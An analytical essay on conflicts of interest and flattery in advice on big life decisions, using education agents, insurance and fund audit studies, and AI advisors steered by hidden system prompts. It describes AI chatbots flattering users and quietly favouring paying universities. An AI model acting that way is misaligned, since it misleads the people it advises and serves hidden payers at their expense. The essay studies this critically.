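# Hidden incentives and flattery in AI advisors on high-stakes life decisions

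## Why advice on large decisions is hard to check

A student who wants a degree abroad has to choose a country, a university and a course, often without having seen any of them. Many students go to an education agent, a person or firm that helps them choose and apply. Universities usually pay the agent, often through a commission that depends on which option the client takes. Students now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT the same questions, and other people ask these systems whether to change jobs or what to do with their savings. An AI system used this way is an AI advisor, whether it is a general chatbot or a company's tool for one kind of decision. Money can distort its advice, as it can an agent's, and so can a tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

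Suppose a 23-year-old engineer in Dhaka wants a master's degree in data science, and her family has saved enough for one attempt. She asks a chatbot whether to choose a university in Melbourne or a cheaper one in Munich, and it recommends Melbourne.

She will have trouble finding out whether that was good advice, even years later. She cannot see how Munich would have turned out, and the results of her choice will come slowly: two years of study, then a first job, then perhaps a residence permit or a return home. By then the labor market will have changed, and the company behind the chatbot will probably have replaced the model that answered her. Because she makes this choice only once, she also cannot use a bad answer to choose better next time, as she could with a restaurant tip.

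The student's income at 30 would be Y(Melbourne) if she goes to Melbourne and Y(Munich) if she goes to Munich. Judged on income alone, the chatbot's recommendation of Melbourne was right if Y(Melbourne) is greater than Y(Munich), but she only ever observes Y(Melbourne). If she earns $60,000, the advice gained her $15,000 a year if she would have earned $45,000 after going to Munich, and cost her $20,000 a year if she would have earned $80,000. Her own experience is the same in both cases. Averages over many graduates help somewhat, but students who pick Melbourne differ from those who pick Munich in money, grades and plans, so the universities may not be the cause of an income gap between the two groups.

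### Credence goods

Economists call such services credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, apply the term where an expert knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. Other writers stress that the buyer may be unable to judge the purchase even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these with more familiar goods. Drivers know what petrol is and where to get it. Shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them, so clothes are a "search good". Wine is an "experience good" because the drinker learns its quality by drinking it.

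A degree is partly an experience good, meaning that students learn its quality by taking it. The student from Dhaka will soon find out whether the lectures are good and what rent costs. The advice to take that degree is harder to judge, because she would have to compare the degree with a course she did not take.

The standard example is the car mechanic, who diagnoses the fault and can then either make the right repair or exploit the customer's ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the customer may have a partial check, because the defect in the old part can show that the repair was necessary. A student who gets advice on a degree has no comparable evidence to inspect. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews later research on fraud in such markets, which usually takes the form of overtreatment, undertreatment or overcharging. An education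 advisor can likewise recommend a two-year degree where a one-year diploma would do, recommend a course too weak to lead to the job the student wants, or bill for help the student never received.

The experiment by Dulleck and colleagues examined four things that might keep an expert honest: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In the Dhaka case, liability would require somebody to establish that the advice was bad, which means knowing Y(Munich). Verifiability lets her confirm that she got the course she was told about, but not that she needed it. Reputation depends on the judgments of earlier clients, each of whom also saw only one outcome. Advisors compete on what clients can compare, which is mostly price, speed and how pleasant the conversation was.

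People can be satisfied with advice on a large decision before they can tell whether it was good. In September 2025, INTO University Partnerships, a company that works with universities and agents on international recruitment, surveyed over 1,600 newly enrolled international students in the US and UK. O'Brien (2026), an INTO executive, reports in *The ChatGPT Generation* that 17 percent of them (about 275 people, going by the percentages) had used AI in their initial search. Of those users, 81 percent found it more helpful than traditional sources such as websites and counselors, and another 15 percent found it about the same. O'Brien treats this as a sign that AI is functionally superior for research before applying. But these students had only just started their courses, so although they could judge whether the answers were quick and clear, they could not yet know whether the answers had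 sent them to the right place.

AI could also help consumers in these markets. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of expert services, starts from the observation that human experts regularly use their superior knowledge to defraud or overcharge customers, which also drives customers away. Generative AI could weaken that advantage by giving consumers cheap access to expert knowledge. The student from Dhaka could ask a chatbot whether her agent's favorite university is as good as the agent claims. This would help her if the chatbot's answer is sound, but she can't check that answer any more easily than she can check the agent's.

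### Chatbots, operators and system prompts

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They then train it further, in part on judgments about which of several answers is better. The model composes each answer from patterns in its training text, what the user has typed and, if the chatbot can search the web, the pages the search returns, rather than looking up a stored verdict.

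The operator is the company that deploys an AI advisor, instructs it and earns money from it. Sometimes the operator also developed the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Other times, a bank, job site or student placement firm pays for access to another company's model and offers it under its own name. So one model can run several advisors whose operators make money in different ways.

Operators control a model largely through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator's software sends to the model with each conversation and that the user normally does not see. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as answering in Bengali, keeping replies short, or referring legal questions to a lawyer. But an operator could just as easily tell the model to list partner universities first. In an agent's office, the student might notice that all the posters on the wall come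 from one university, but in a chat window she sees only the reply.

### Steering, flattery and honest error

The recommendation of Melbourne could be bad for at least three reasons, and the student would read much the same sentence in each case.

Steering means moving a person toward an option because it benefits the advisor or the operator. Suppose the chatbot belongs to a placement firm, and the Melbourne university pays the firm for every student who enrolls while the Munich university pays nothing. The firm has a conflict of interest, meaning that it gains from advice that is worse for the client. One line in the system prompt can make the chatbot recommend Melbourne without saying anything false. For example, it can describe Melbourne's internships at length and leave out Munich's lower fees. A better-informed model would not solve this, since it might just produce better arguments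 for Melbourne. A remedy has to change the payment or the instructions, or make the student aware of them.

Flattery, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy, means agreeing with or praising a person more than the facts support. Suppose that nobody pays a commission for recommending Melbourne. The student tells the chatbot that she has wanted to live there since school and that her grades are surely good enough for a scholarship, and it calls this an excellent plan. Some applicants have noticed this tendency. *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), a study by UCAS, Britain's shared undergraduate admissions service, quotes a student on feedback for the personal statement, the essay that goes with an application. This student finds teachers more constructive and critical, whereas "AI just wants to please." A ban on commissions would not prevent flattery. Developers have to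 deal with it in training, though the student can help a little by asking without revealing which answer she hopes for.

AI advice can be wrong even when nobody has paid to influence it and the user isn't eager for a particular answer. The model may have learned last year's tuition fee, or a visa rule that the government has since changed. Mistakes about visas are particularly harmful at the moment. O'Flynn (2026), in *Australia loses ground to UK and US in international student race*, reports that approval prospects, policy stability and the certainty of work after graduation now influence the choice of destination earlier than before. Better data and regular checking can correct such errors, and students do check. In the UCAS survey, 73 percent of AI users said they had at some point received incorrect information from AI. Richards, in *Three ways prospective students are using AI when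 applying to higher education*, quotes a student who got the wrong grade requirements for a course and looked up the right ones on the university's website.

That check worked because an official page lists the entry grades, but there is no such reference for which university a particular student should attend. Clients can therefore catch errors in single facts, but they have no similar way to catch a slanted selection of true facts or unearned praise.

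Bias from a model's training data can be mistaken for deliberate steering. If the data contains more English-language text about Australian universities than about German ones, the model may suggest Melbourne to nearly everyone, even though no university has paid for it. This bias, called a baseline skew, looks like paid steering from the outside because it pushes every user in the same direction. Anyone who wants to accuse an operator of steering therefore has to measure the skew first.

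The faults respond differently when circumstances change. Steering depends on who pays, so if Munich began to pay the placement firm and Melbourne stopped, the recommendation would tend to switch. Flattery depends on what the user wants, so a student with identical grades and a lifelong love of Munich would be advised to choose Munich. An error about fees persists whoever pays and whatever the student hopes, until somebody corrects it. Steering and flattery can overlap in practice, because an operator that sells subscriptions gains when users come back, and users may come back for flattery. Even then, the flattery supports the university the student already prefers rather than the one that pays.

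An outside auditor can use these differences by sending an AI advisor the same request many times, changing one feature at a time. The student has a single conversation, in which she could rephrase her question but could not change who pays the operator.

### How many people ask AI for this kind of advice

IDP Education surveyed almost 8,000 students about study abroad in July and August 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *Multiple possibilities now the norm for student globetrotters* (2025), 54 percent of prospective students had used or planned to use generative AI to help select institutions, up from 35 percent a year earlier, and 53 percent had used or planned to use it to help choose a subject. The Koala, an Australian news site on international education, reports that the respondents came from 134 countries and that the figure for selecting institutions was 63 percent among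 Chinese students.

IDP has a commercial interest in student recruitment, though this does not make its survey numbers wrong. It places students and, by its own account, accompanies them from course search to the start of the course and partners with more than 1,000 institutions in six countries. Elsewhere it calls the institutions its partners and the students its customers. Joanna Storti, one of its directors, concluded from the survey that institutions must rethink how they market and recruit. That conclusion favors IDP, which offers universities data and recruitment services.

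The size of the jump needs correcting because the 35 percent was a low point. Between August 2023 and August 2024, IDP recorded a fall of almost 10 percentage points in students' willingness to use AI to choose an institution. If the questions are comparable, the 2023 figure was near 45 percent, and the rise over two years was closer to 10 points than to 19. The 54 percent also includes people who only intended to use AI. IDP's newer survey, *Emerging Futures 9, Voice of the International Student* (2026), drew more than 5,800 responses. IDP's announcement of it gave no figure for AI, but it did report that 78 percent of students were considering more than one destination, up from 66 percent in October 2024, so there is presumably more for AI tools to compare.

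Surveys of actual use vary widely in their results. INTO's 17 percent is the lowest, perhaps because those students had finished searching some time before the survey. In the United States, EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 46 percent of more than 5,000 high school students used AI in their search, up from 26 percent in spring 2025. Among the AI users UCAS surveyed in November 2025, 48 percent had used it to explore higher education. One of them gave this as a typical question: "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" Going to a human agent does not necessarily avoid AI, since 71 percent of the agents in INTO's *AI in the advisory ecosystem* use AI tools in their work daily or weekly.

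The habit extends beyond education. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* cites consumer reports in which 62 to 74 percent of American Millennials and Generation Z use generative AI to manage their finances. Anthropic has studied the personal guidance that people seek from its Claude models.

People who use AI for advice don't necessarily follow it. Only 10 percent of the AI users in the UCAS survey trusted AI with important decisions. Among those who had used it to explore higher education, 8 percent said they would probably drop a university after a negative response from AI, compared with 48 percent after a bad open day. But stated intentions may understate the effect. In the American survey, EAB asked what students had already done, and 18 percent had removed a college from consideration because of information in AI-generated search results. The two groups differ in country and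 age, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Students mostly use AI early, to shorten a long list of options, and keep the final choice for themselves, their parents and their teachers. But the AI can still limit that choice by leaving options off the list. A psychology student at Swinburne University of Technology told IDP, in a comment The Koala printed, that AI had helped her narrow down her options before she spoke to a counselor. If an AI advisor has already left out an option such as Munich, the counselor may never hear that it was a possibility.

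## How commission changes what human advisors recommend

A human agent may leave Munich off the list too, because the agent earns nothing from a university that pays no commission. ICEF Monitor's *Australia expands regulatory oversight of education agents and announces new integrity measures* (2023) quotes Christine Nixon's review for the Australian government, which estimated that about 75 percent of international students in Australia use an agent.

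Researchers have studied commissions much more closely in finance than in education, so most of the good evidence on steering comes from studies of people who sell insurance and mutual funds. The evidence on education is mostly payment figures and testimony.

### How the money reaches the agent

An agent starts by making an agreement with a university. In Australia, the university is responsible for the agents it engages, and Nixon found that regulators played no part in supervising them. The agent promotes the university's courses, helps students apply and often helps with their visas. The university pays the agent a commission, which is a share of the tuition, only after a student enrolls and pays fees. If the agent advises the student from Dhaka to work for another year before deciding, the agent earns nothing, even if the advice is good.

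Academic Jobs' *Australian Universities' High Commissions to Offshore Agents for International Student Recruitment*, an article on a careers site, reports that universities typically pay agents 11 to 17 percent of first-year tuition, or roughly A$5,000 to A$10,000 per student, and lower rates for later years. The Australian Government Department of Education's *Improving Integrity in the International Education Sector*, an analysis written to support a change in commission rules, cites media reports that some institutions pay as much as 50 percent of a year's tuition (A$15,000 on tuition of A$30,000), plus substantial bonuses.

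Those reports describe the top of the range. The department based its own cost estimates on an average commission of only A$1,021 for each student recruited abroad. Its average for vocational courses was A$683, about 5 percent of the average annual fee of A$13,440. The department concedes that data on the value of commissions are very limited, so any "typical" rate is somewhat uncertain.

Academic Jobs, citing the annual report of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), reports that UNSW paid agents A$133.3 million in 2024, up from A$78 million in 2023. It puts the total for Australian universities at over A$530 million. UNSW's payments equaled about 9.5 percent of the A$1.4 billion it received in fees from international students, but some of those students came without an agent. If students who came through agents paid three-quarters of the fees, in line with Nixon's national figure, UNSW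 paid agents about 13 percent of those students' fees across all years of study. A commission of 11 to 17 percent on the first year alone would hardly add up to that much, so UNSW probably also pays for later years, pays bonuses, or pays higher rates than the article gives.

Agents can also charge the student. Nobody seems to know how often or how much, and the department lists this among the gaps in its data. It also says that overseas students are often unaware of the commission. A family that has paid an agent a few hundred dollars may reasonably assume that the agent works for them, even though the university is paying the agent ten times as much.

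An agent can also earn two commissions on one student. Once the student has started a course in the host country, the agent can arrange a move to another institution, called an onshore transfer, and collect a commission from that institution too. Some colleges specialize in attracting students this way because it saves them the cost of recruiting abroad. The department describes cases in which an agent misinforms a student before she leaves home, she enrolls in an unsuitable course, and she then wants to transfer, so the agent's bad advice creates demand for a second paid service. Australia has since moved to ban commissions on such transfers.

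### When a commission outweighs the better fit

Suppose an agent is choosing between two universities to recommend. The agent receives a commission of c_A if the student goes to university A and c_B if she goes to university B. The student gets a value of u_A or u_B, measured in money, and A suits her better. The agent gives her value some weight λ, out of conscience, concern for reputation or fear of liability. The agent therefore compares c_A + λu_A with c_B + λu_B, and recommends B when

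c_B − c_A > λ(u_A − u_B)

The left side is what the agent gains by recommending B. The right side is what the student loses, multiplied by how much the agent cares.

Suppose both universities charge A$30,000, and A pays a 10 percent commission while B pays 18 percent. The agent earns A$3,000 for A and A$5,400 for B, or A$2,400 more for B. If he values the student's money as much as his own (λ = 1), he will recommend B only if it costs the student less than A$2,400. If he values each of her dollars at 20 cents of his own (λ = 0.2), he will recommend B even if it leaves her A$11,000 worse off. The table shows how much the student can lose, in Australian dollars, before the agent stops recommending B.

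| Commission from A and from B | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 18% | 2,400 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Nothing and 18% | 5,400 | 27,000 | 108,000 |
| 10% and 50% | 12,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |

The middle row of the table resembles a choice between Munich and Melbourne in which only Melbourne pays a commission. The columns matter as much as the rows. Clients rarely find out that advice on a degree was bad, so reputation and liability add little to λ, and most of it has to come from the advisor's conscience.

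A single rate for every university would not remove the problem, because a percentage of a high fee is worth more than the same percentage of a low one. At 15 percent, an agent earns A$6,750 on a course that costs A$45,000 and A$3,000 on one that costs A$20,000. Bonuses can distort advice even more, and the advice a student gets could then depend on how many others the agent has already enrolled. Suppose university B also pays A$10,000 when an agent enrolls a twentieth student. An agent who has enrolled nineteen would get A$15,400 for enrolling the next student there. With λ at 0.2, he would recommend university B unless university A was worth at least A$62,000 more to her.

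The rule doesn't account for the agent earning nothing if the student ignores the recommendation. This matters a good deal in practice, because commission can then reward flattery as well as steering. Suppose instead that B both suits the student better and pays more, but she has her heart set on A. If the agent recommends A, there is an 80 percent chance she will enroll. If he argues for B, he has a 40 percent chance of persuading her, and otherwise she leaves. His expected commission is 0.8 × 3,000 = A$2,400 from recommending A and 0.4 × 5,400 = A$2,160 from arguing for B. If he cares only about commission, he will tell her that A is an excellent choice.

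The same rule applies to the operator of an AI advisor that takes such payments, except that the operator can set λ through the system prompt.

Some economists think commissions can be useful. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, summarize a model by Inderst and Ottaviani in which the makers of financial products pay commissions so that advisors will find out which product suits which client. In the decision rule, the agent already knows u_A and u_B. A real agent has to learn about the courses, their entry requirements and the student, and might not bother on a flat salary. So a commission does not prove that clients get bad advice. Under the rule, the difference between the two commissions tilts the recommendation, but their overall level may pay for the agent's research.

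In a later model by Inderst and Ottaviani, naive clients, who ignore how commissions affect the advisor, receive less suitable recommendations than clients who take the payments into account. If the department is right that overseas students often don't know about commissions, many of them can't take them into account.

### What is known about education agents

The direct evidence on education agents is mostly testimony. According to the Australian Government Department of Education, a 2024 Senate inquiry heard that some agents direct genuine students to courses that are unsuitable for them but profitable for the agent and the college. Mukesh Chander, who runs a private college, told senators that commission rates were skyrocketing. At an earlier parliamentary hearing, Sharon Cook, the president of ISANA, an association for international education, said misinformation from agents was leading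 students to leave their main course and hop between others. These witnesses know the trade, but some have a stake in it, since a college that pays commissions would like to pay less. Their testimony can establish that steering happens, but not how often.

The number of students who transfer between institutions comes closest to measuring the effect of commission. Transfers made up about 9 percent of international enrollments in Australia in 2024, and by May 2025 the number for that year was on course to match or exceed the 2024 level. For its cost estimates, the department assumed that 78 percent of students who transfer use an agent. Vocational colleges account for 72 percent of these agent-assisted transfers. About 4 percent of all institutions get more than half of their enrollments from them. A business model based on transfers seems a likelier explanation for this than students changing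 their minds.

Still, the transfer rate is a poor measure of bad advice. A student may transfer because an agent wanted a second commission, because her plans changed, or because she chose the wrong course on her own. The department could not separate genuine transfers from induced ones, and it treated all of them as genuine in its calculations. The rate also misses students who were steered to the wrong university by an agent at the start and stayed until they graduated. The department found only limited research on the question that matters most here, which is how well agents match students to courses and how commissions affect the match.

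Agents have a reasonable case, because they deal every week with foreign universities and Australian visa forms that a family in Dhaka may never have dealt with. The department accepts that students need this guidance most before they arrive. It also expects some students who transfer without an agent to end up in a less suitable course. The International Student Education Agents Association warned that a blanket ban on transfer commissions could cut students off from support. Other critics pointed out that if agents charged students instead of colleges, students might lose the protection of the rules that govern colleges.

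The worst conduct may also be concentrated in a small group of colleges. ICEF Monitor reports that Brendan O'Connor, then Australia's minister for skills, said the problems lay with "more than 12 but less than 100" vocational colleges. Australia had around 800 vocational colleges teaching international students at the time.

These are good arguments for having agents, but they are less relevant to whether an agent recommends the right university. An agent can complete a visa application without mistakes for a student who would have been better off studying in Munich.

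### Undercover clients in Boston

Financial advice is easier to judge than advice on degrees, because researchers can often work out which of two products leaves a given client better off. They can then send people to pose as that client and record what the advisor recommends.

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent professional mystery shoppers to financial advisors in the Boston area. Schoar (2015) reports in *Middle Class Economics Forum* that the shoppers made more than 250 visits and asked how to invest retirement savings held outside their employer's plan. Half were in their 30s and half in their early 50s.

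The shoppers brought different portfolios and beliefs. Some wanted to chase returns by buying whatever had gone up recently, a mistake that benefits an advisor, who can sell them something new. Others held a lot of stock in the company they worked for, a mistake that doesn't benefit the advisor in this way. A third group already had what textbooks recommend, a diversified portfolio of index funds, which track a whole market at low cost. They needed little help, and an advisor who told them so would have little to sell.

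Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisors encouraged the return-chasers and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on clients who arrived with a good low-cost portfolio. According to Schoar, advisors encouraged index funds in only 7.5 percent of the sessions and strongly pushed active funds in 50 percent. When advisors mentioned fees at all, they usually played them down. Encouraging the return-chasers combined flattery with steering, since the advisor agreed with a client's mistaken belief and earned money by doing so.

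The researchers varied the client but not how advisors were paid, so the audit is good evidence of how advisors respond to a client's beliefs and weaker evidence that commissions caused the response. Schoar reports that advisors with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers. But advisors choose which kind of business to enter, and the more scrupulous ones may prefer to work under the stricter rules.

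### Life insurance in India

The Indian experiments by Anagol and colleagues involve life insurance, where the right choice is unusually clear. Term insurance pays out only if the client dies during the years it covers. Whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with a savings plan. At the time of the study, a 35-year-old man could buy an endowment policy with initial cover of 500,000 rupees from the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC) for 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years. He could instead get the same initial cover from a term policy for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8 percent. After 25 years, the endowment policy would be worth 878,000 rupees and the savings 1,321,686. The term policy and savings would also have given his family more if he had died in any year before then.

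The agent, however, has a financial incentive to sell the endowment policy. One bank that sold MetLife policies capped the first-year commission at 35 percent of the premium for policies with a savings element and 25 percent for term insurance. If those caps applied to the two LIC policies, the agent would earn up to 692 rupees in the first year from the term policy and up to 8,815 rupees, nearly 13 times as much, from the endowment policy. Most of the gap comes from the endowment policy's larger premium rather than its higher commission rate.

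Anagol and colleagues trained local people, mostly men in their late 30s, to visit agents with a memorized script and ask for a recommendation. In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the visitors say they preferred to save in a bank. In 60 more trial visits with the new line, only 9 percent of the recommendations were for term insurance alone.

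The main experiment covered 557 visits to 304 agents. The researchers randomly assigned the visitor one of two needs. He wanted either affordable cover for his family, which calls for term insurance, or help with saving because he lacked discipline, for which whole life is at least defensible. They independently assigned whether he told the agent he had heard good things about term insurance or about whole life, so his belief matched his need in some visits and contradicted it in others.

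When the visitor needed term insurance, 5 percent of agents recommended only term insurance and 74 percent recommended only whole life. One agent, asked for term insurance, replied, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" The table, calculated from the counts for each group, gives the share of visits in which the agent recommended any term insurance.

| | Had heard that term is good | Had heard that whole life is good |
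|---|---|---|
| Needed affordable cover | 25% | 13% |
| Needed help with saving | 12% | 2% |

Agents recommended term insurance about 12 percentage points more often when the client needed it, and about 10 points more often when the client had heard good things about it. They gave hearsay nearly as much weight as the client's actual situation.

The bottom row is more surprising. These visitors had a plausible need for whole life, which paid the higher commission, and some of them wrongly believed that term insurance was right for them. An agent who cared only about the commission rate should have corrected them. Most agents did leave term insurance out of their recommendations, but the mistaken belief still raised the share of visits in which they included it from about 2 percent to 12 percent. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a client puts the sale at risk, which is the same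 trade-off as in the example of the student set on university A.

The visitor's belief influenced the agents about as much when he had just described a need that contradicted it as when he had not. If they had been treating the belief as a clue to what he needed, rather than flattering him, it should have counted for less. The agents also gave up very little by agreeing, because they mostly added term insurance on top of whole life and the total premium they proposed hardly changed. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) conclude in the published version of *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* that agents seem to aim for the largest premium a customer will pay, and so the largest commission, instead of working out how much cover the customer needs.

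Clients got slightly better advice when they mentioned a rival agent or showed some knowledge of insurance. Among clients who needed term insurance but believed in whole life, saying that their information came from a rival agent rather than a friend raised the share of recommendations that included term insurance from 9 to 19 percent, though mentioning a rival had no clear effect across all visits. In a separate experiment with 217 visits, agents included term insurance 27 percent of the time for clients who showed some knowledge of insurance, compared with 18 percent for clients who admitted to knowing little. That difference is only marginally significant, and agents were not clearly more likely to recommend term insurance alone to knowledgeable clients.

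### What happened when one commission became visible

On July 1, 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one product, the unit-linked insurance policy (ULIP), which invests the client's savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose a ULIP's total charges. Under the new rule, clients could also see how much of those charges went to the agent, which gave them new information about the agent's motives but not about the total cost.

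Anagol and colleagues arranged 257 visits to ask agents about ULIPs in the weeks before and after that date. The share of recommendations that included a ULIP fell from 83 to 56 percent. The share that included whole life, for which agents still didn't have to disclose their commission, rose from 15 to 43 percent. Term insurance stayed at about 1 percent. Agents had switched from recommending one high-commission product to another, and clients were no better off.

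The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not assign the date at random. More of the visits after July 1 were to agents who sold policies from LIC, a government-owned insurer, and agents of such insurers recommended ULIPs less often in general. Adjusting for this and for the place of the meeting shrinks the drop from roughly 25 percentage points to 19. The drop came abruptly in the week of the change, so a gradual loss of interest in ULIPs is an unlikely explanation. The episode is weak evidence about the effect of a rule that covered every product, since agents would then have had no product with an undisclosed commission to switch to.

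Anagol and colleagues offer a model of why a bad product like whole life may survive in a market with dozens of insurers, even though a rival could sell term insurance, explain why it is better and take the customers. In the model, informed clients buy the cheaper policy whatever an agent tells them, while uninformed clients buy whole life once an agent has tried to persuade them. A higher commission leads agents to try to persuade more people.

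In the model, competition between insurers can make the good product, term insurance, cheaper and the bad one, whole life, more expensive. If each unit of cover costs the insurer 40 and demand disappears at a price of 100, a single insurer would sell term insurance at 70 with no commission, and whole life at 80 with a commission of 20. When a second insurer enters, the price of term insurance falls to its cost of 40 because informed clients compare prices. For whole life, the insurers compete for agents' effort instead. If every 2 units of commission that one insurer pays cancel the effect of 1 unit paid by the other, both end up paying a commission of 30 and charging a price of 85.

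Universities that recruit through agents may face similar competition. Academic Jobs reports that Australian universities outside the Group of Eight, the country's leading research universities, pay agents proportionally higher rates to compete. This would hardly affect students who choose by reputation and fees, but those who rely on an agent could be getting advice from someone who earns more for recommending a less attractive university.

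### Advisors who make the same mistakes with their own money

Some of the Indian agents may not have known that their advice was poor. The official study guide for new agents contained the false claim that no combination of other products could replicate whole life insurance. The 2017 version of the study by Anagol and colleagues adds a survey of agents because poor advice could come from limited product knowledge as well as from commissions.

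Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this possibility by looking at what advisors buy for themselves. An advisor who recommends expensive funds only for the commission should hold cheap ones in his own account. The data, described in their 2018 manuscript, came from two Canadian mutual fund dealers and ran from 1999 to 2013. They covered 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisors with personal portfolios at their own firm. These advisors earned part of their pay from commissions on fund sales and could recommend any mutual fund, and Canadian law did not impose a fiduciary duty on them.

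The advisors invested their own money much as their clients did. They traded often, chased returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. The funds in their accounts charged an average of 2.43 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.36 percent in their clients' accounts. After fees and adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks. For the average client, with 55,300 Canadian dollars invested, that shortfall is around 1,650 dollars a year.

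Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisors hold bad funds just so they can tell clients they own them too. Clients could see an advisor's portfolio only if he chose to show it to them. Advisors kept investing the same way after they left the industry and no longer had clients to impress. They had also invested that way before they joined the industry, which makes it harder to blame their habits on sales training.

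The decision rule covers these advisors if u_A and u_B stand for what the advisor believes the options are worth to the client. If he thinks B is better, the right side of the inequality is negative, and he recommends B even when both options pay him the same. A higher λ, meaning more concern for the client, only strengthens his preference for the wrong option. His error is the human counterpart of a baseline skew, and changing how he is paid would not correct it. Linnainmaa and colleagues therefore expect that removing conflicts of interest would reduce the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope.

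The finding also weakens one reading of the Boston audit, since some of the advisors who pushed active funds there may have owned the same funds themselves. It explains much less of what happened in India in July 2010. Agents learned nothing new about ULIPs that week. The only change was that clients would see the commission, and many agents promptly recommended other products.

The Canadian data do not rule out self-interest either. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that advisors sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves, although differences in belief explained most of the variation in what advisors earned. In their 2018 manuscript, Linnainmaa and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may be decisive for some advisors, and that other firms and countries may differ.

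Linnainmaa and colleagues also raise the possibility that the conflict of interest lies with the firm, which could profit from expensive funds by hiring advisors who honestly believe in them. They do not think this happened at the two dealers they studied, where the advisors were franchisees whom the dealers barely screened. Nobody has to tell an advisor hired for his beliefs to steer clients toward expensive funds, and testing his sincerity would not reveal the conflict. The operator of an AI advisor could similarly try several models and deploy the one that already favors the universities that pay.

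## Where commercial interest can enter an AI advisor's answer

An operator can profit from advice in ways other than choosing a convenient model, and sellers can influence an answer without paying the operator. Suppose the student from Dhaka types, "Which master's program should I apply to?" Commercial interests can affect the answer when developers train the model, and later when the AI advisor follows a system prompt, asks her questions, searches a course catalog, reads web pages or calls another company's software. An advertisement may also appear next to the finished answer.

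| Entry point | Who could pay | What changes | What the student sees | In use in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog | Universities pay its owner | Which programs the advisor can find | The programs listed, but not the missing ones | Partner catalogs, yes |
| System prompt | Universities pay the operator | Order, emphasis and omissions | Nothing | No public example in a major chatbot |
| Questions | Universities pay the operator | Which of her needs count | The questions, but not the ones left out | Perplexity tried a version |
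| Web pages | Universities pay marketing firms | The evidence the model reads | Sometimes a link | Yes |
| Tool results | Advertisers pay the tool's owner | The options the model receives | Whatever the model passes on | Yes, but rarely |
| Training | Nobody pays for one answer, but the developer earns more | The model's habits | Nothing | No public example |
| Ad beside the answer | Advertisers pay the operator | What surrounds the answer | A labeled ad | Yes |

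### Four tiers of influence

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities. Let x be an option such as the Melbourne degree, u the student's preferences, c the conversation and π a commercial intervention, such as an extra line in the system prompt. The influence is

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

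where do(π) means that somebody makes the intervention and do(∅) means that nobody does. If the advisor recommends Melbourne to 45 of 100 similar students with the extra line and to 30 without it, the influence is 0.15. The 30 include any baseline skew.

Qiu and Mei sort interventions into four tiers. In the first, the advisor names a product because someone has paid for the mention. This makes the Melbourne degree a sponsored option, which means that its seller pays the operator if the advisor shows or recommends it, or if the client buys it.

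The second tier is framing, which promotes a category or a way of looking at the choice. Suppose the advisor builds its answer around Australia for 40 percent of students like her, and recommends the Melbourne degree in half of those answers and in no others. It then recommends the degree to 20 percent of these students. If paid framing raises the share of answers built around Australia to 60 percent, the advisor recommends the degree to 30 percent of them, although nobody paid for a mention of Melbourne. Qiu and Mei expect industry associations and dominant companies to be the natural buyers. In their financial example, an answer about retirement subtly favors active management over index funds, much as the Boston advisors did.

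The third tier changes what the user does next, through a suggested link, a follow-up question or the choice of which company's search tool to use. Over many conversations, the fourth changes what she wants, for example when the advisor treats a place in the rankings as the mark of a good degree until she does too.

An auditor can search an answer for a product's name, but must compare the answer with an uninfluenced one to detect framing, and follow people for months to detect a change in their preferences. One reply can also combine several tiers. Qiu and Mei concede that much of the evidence on the upper three tiers shows what is feasible, and that companies have so far concentrated on the first tier. They also do not consider all commercial influence harmful, since a promotion can tell a student about a good course she would have missed.

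### Catalogs owned by recruiters

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian student recruitment platform ApplyBoard (2026) announced an app inside ChatGPT that lets students search for programs and get guidance on admissions. ApplyBoard presented it to universities and colleges as a "student acquisition channel" and promised them more applicants and greater visibility. To sell the app, it argued that an AI summary may already have determined a student's shortlist by the time she contacts an institution.

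The description for students is different. According to the copy of the app's listing in App Tracker's *ApplyBoard*, students enter a field of study, destination, budget and start date, and the app offers a shortlist "tailored to your academic goals and financial needs." Both descriptions can be true, but students read only this one, and it doesn't mention that the institutions are also ApplyBoard's customers.

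In the announcement, ApplyBoard did not disclose how it earns money from a student who arrives through ChatGPT, whether some universities pay more than others, whether payment affects the order of the shortlist, or whether OpenAI gets a share. ApplyBoard says it helps more than 1,500 institutions expand their reach and works with over 5,000 recruitment partners. Companies in this trade usually earn a commission on each enrolled student, so that is the most likely arrangement here, but the announcement does not confirm it. Recruiters who use the platform get more information about what they can earn themselves. ApplyBoard's *Product Features 2025* offers them add-on services, such as language tests and international payments, with "clearly displayed earning potential."

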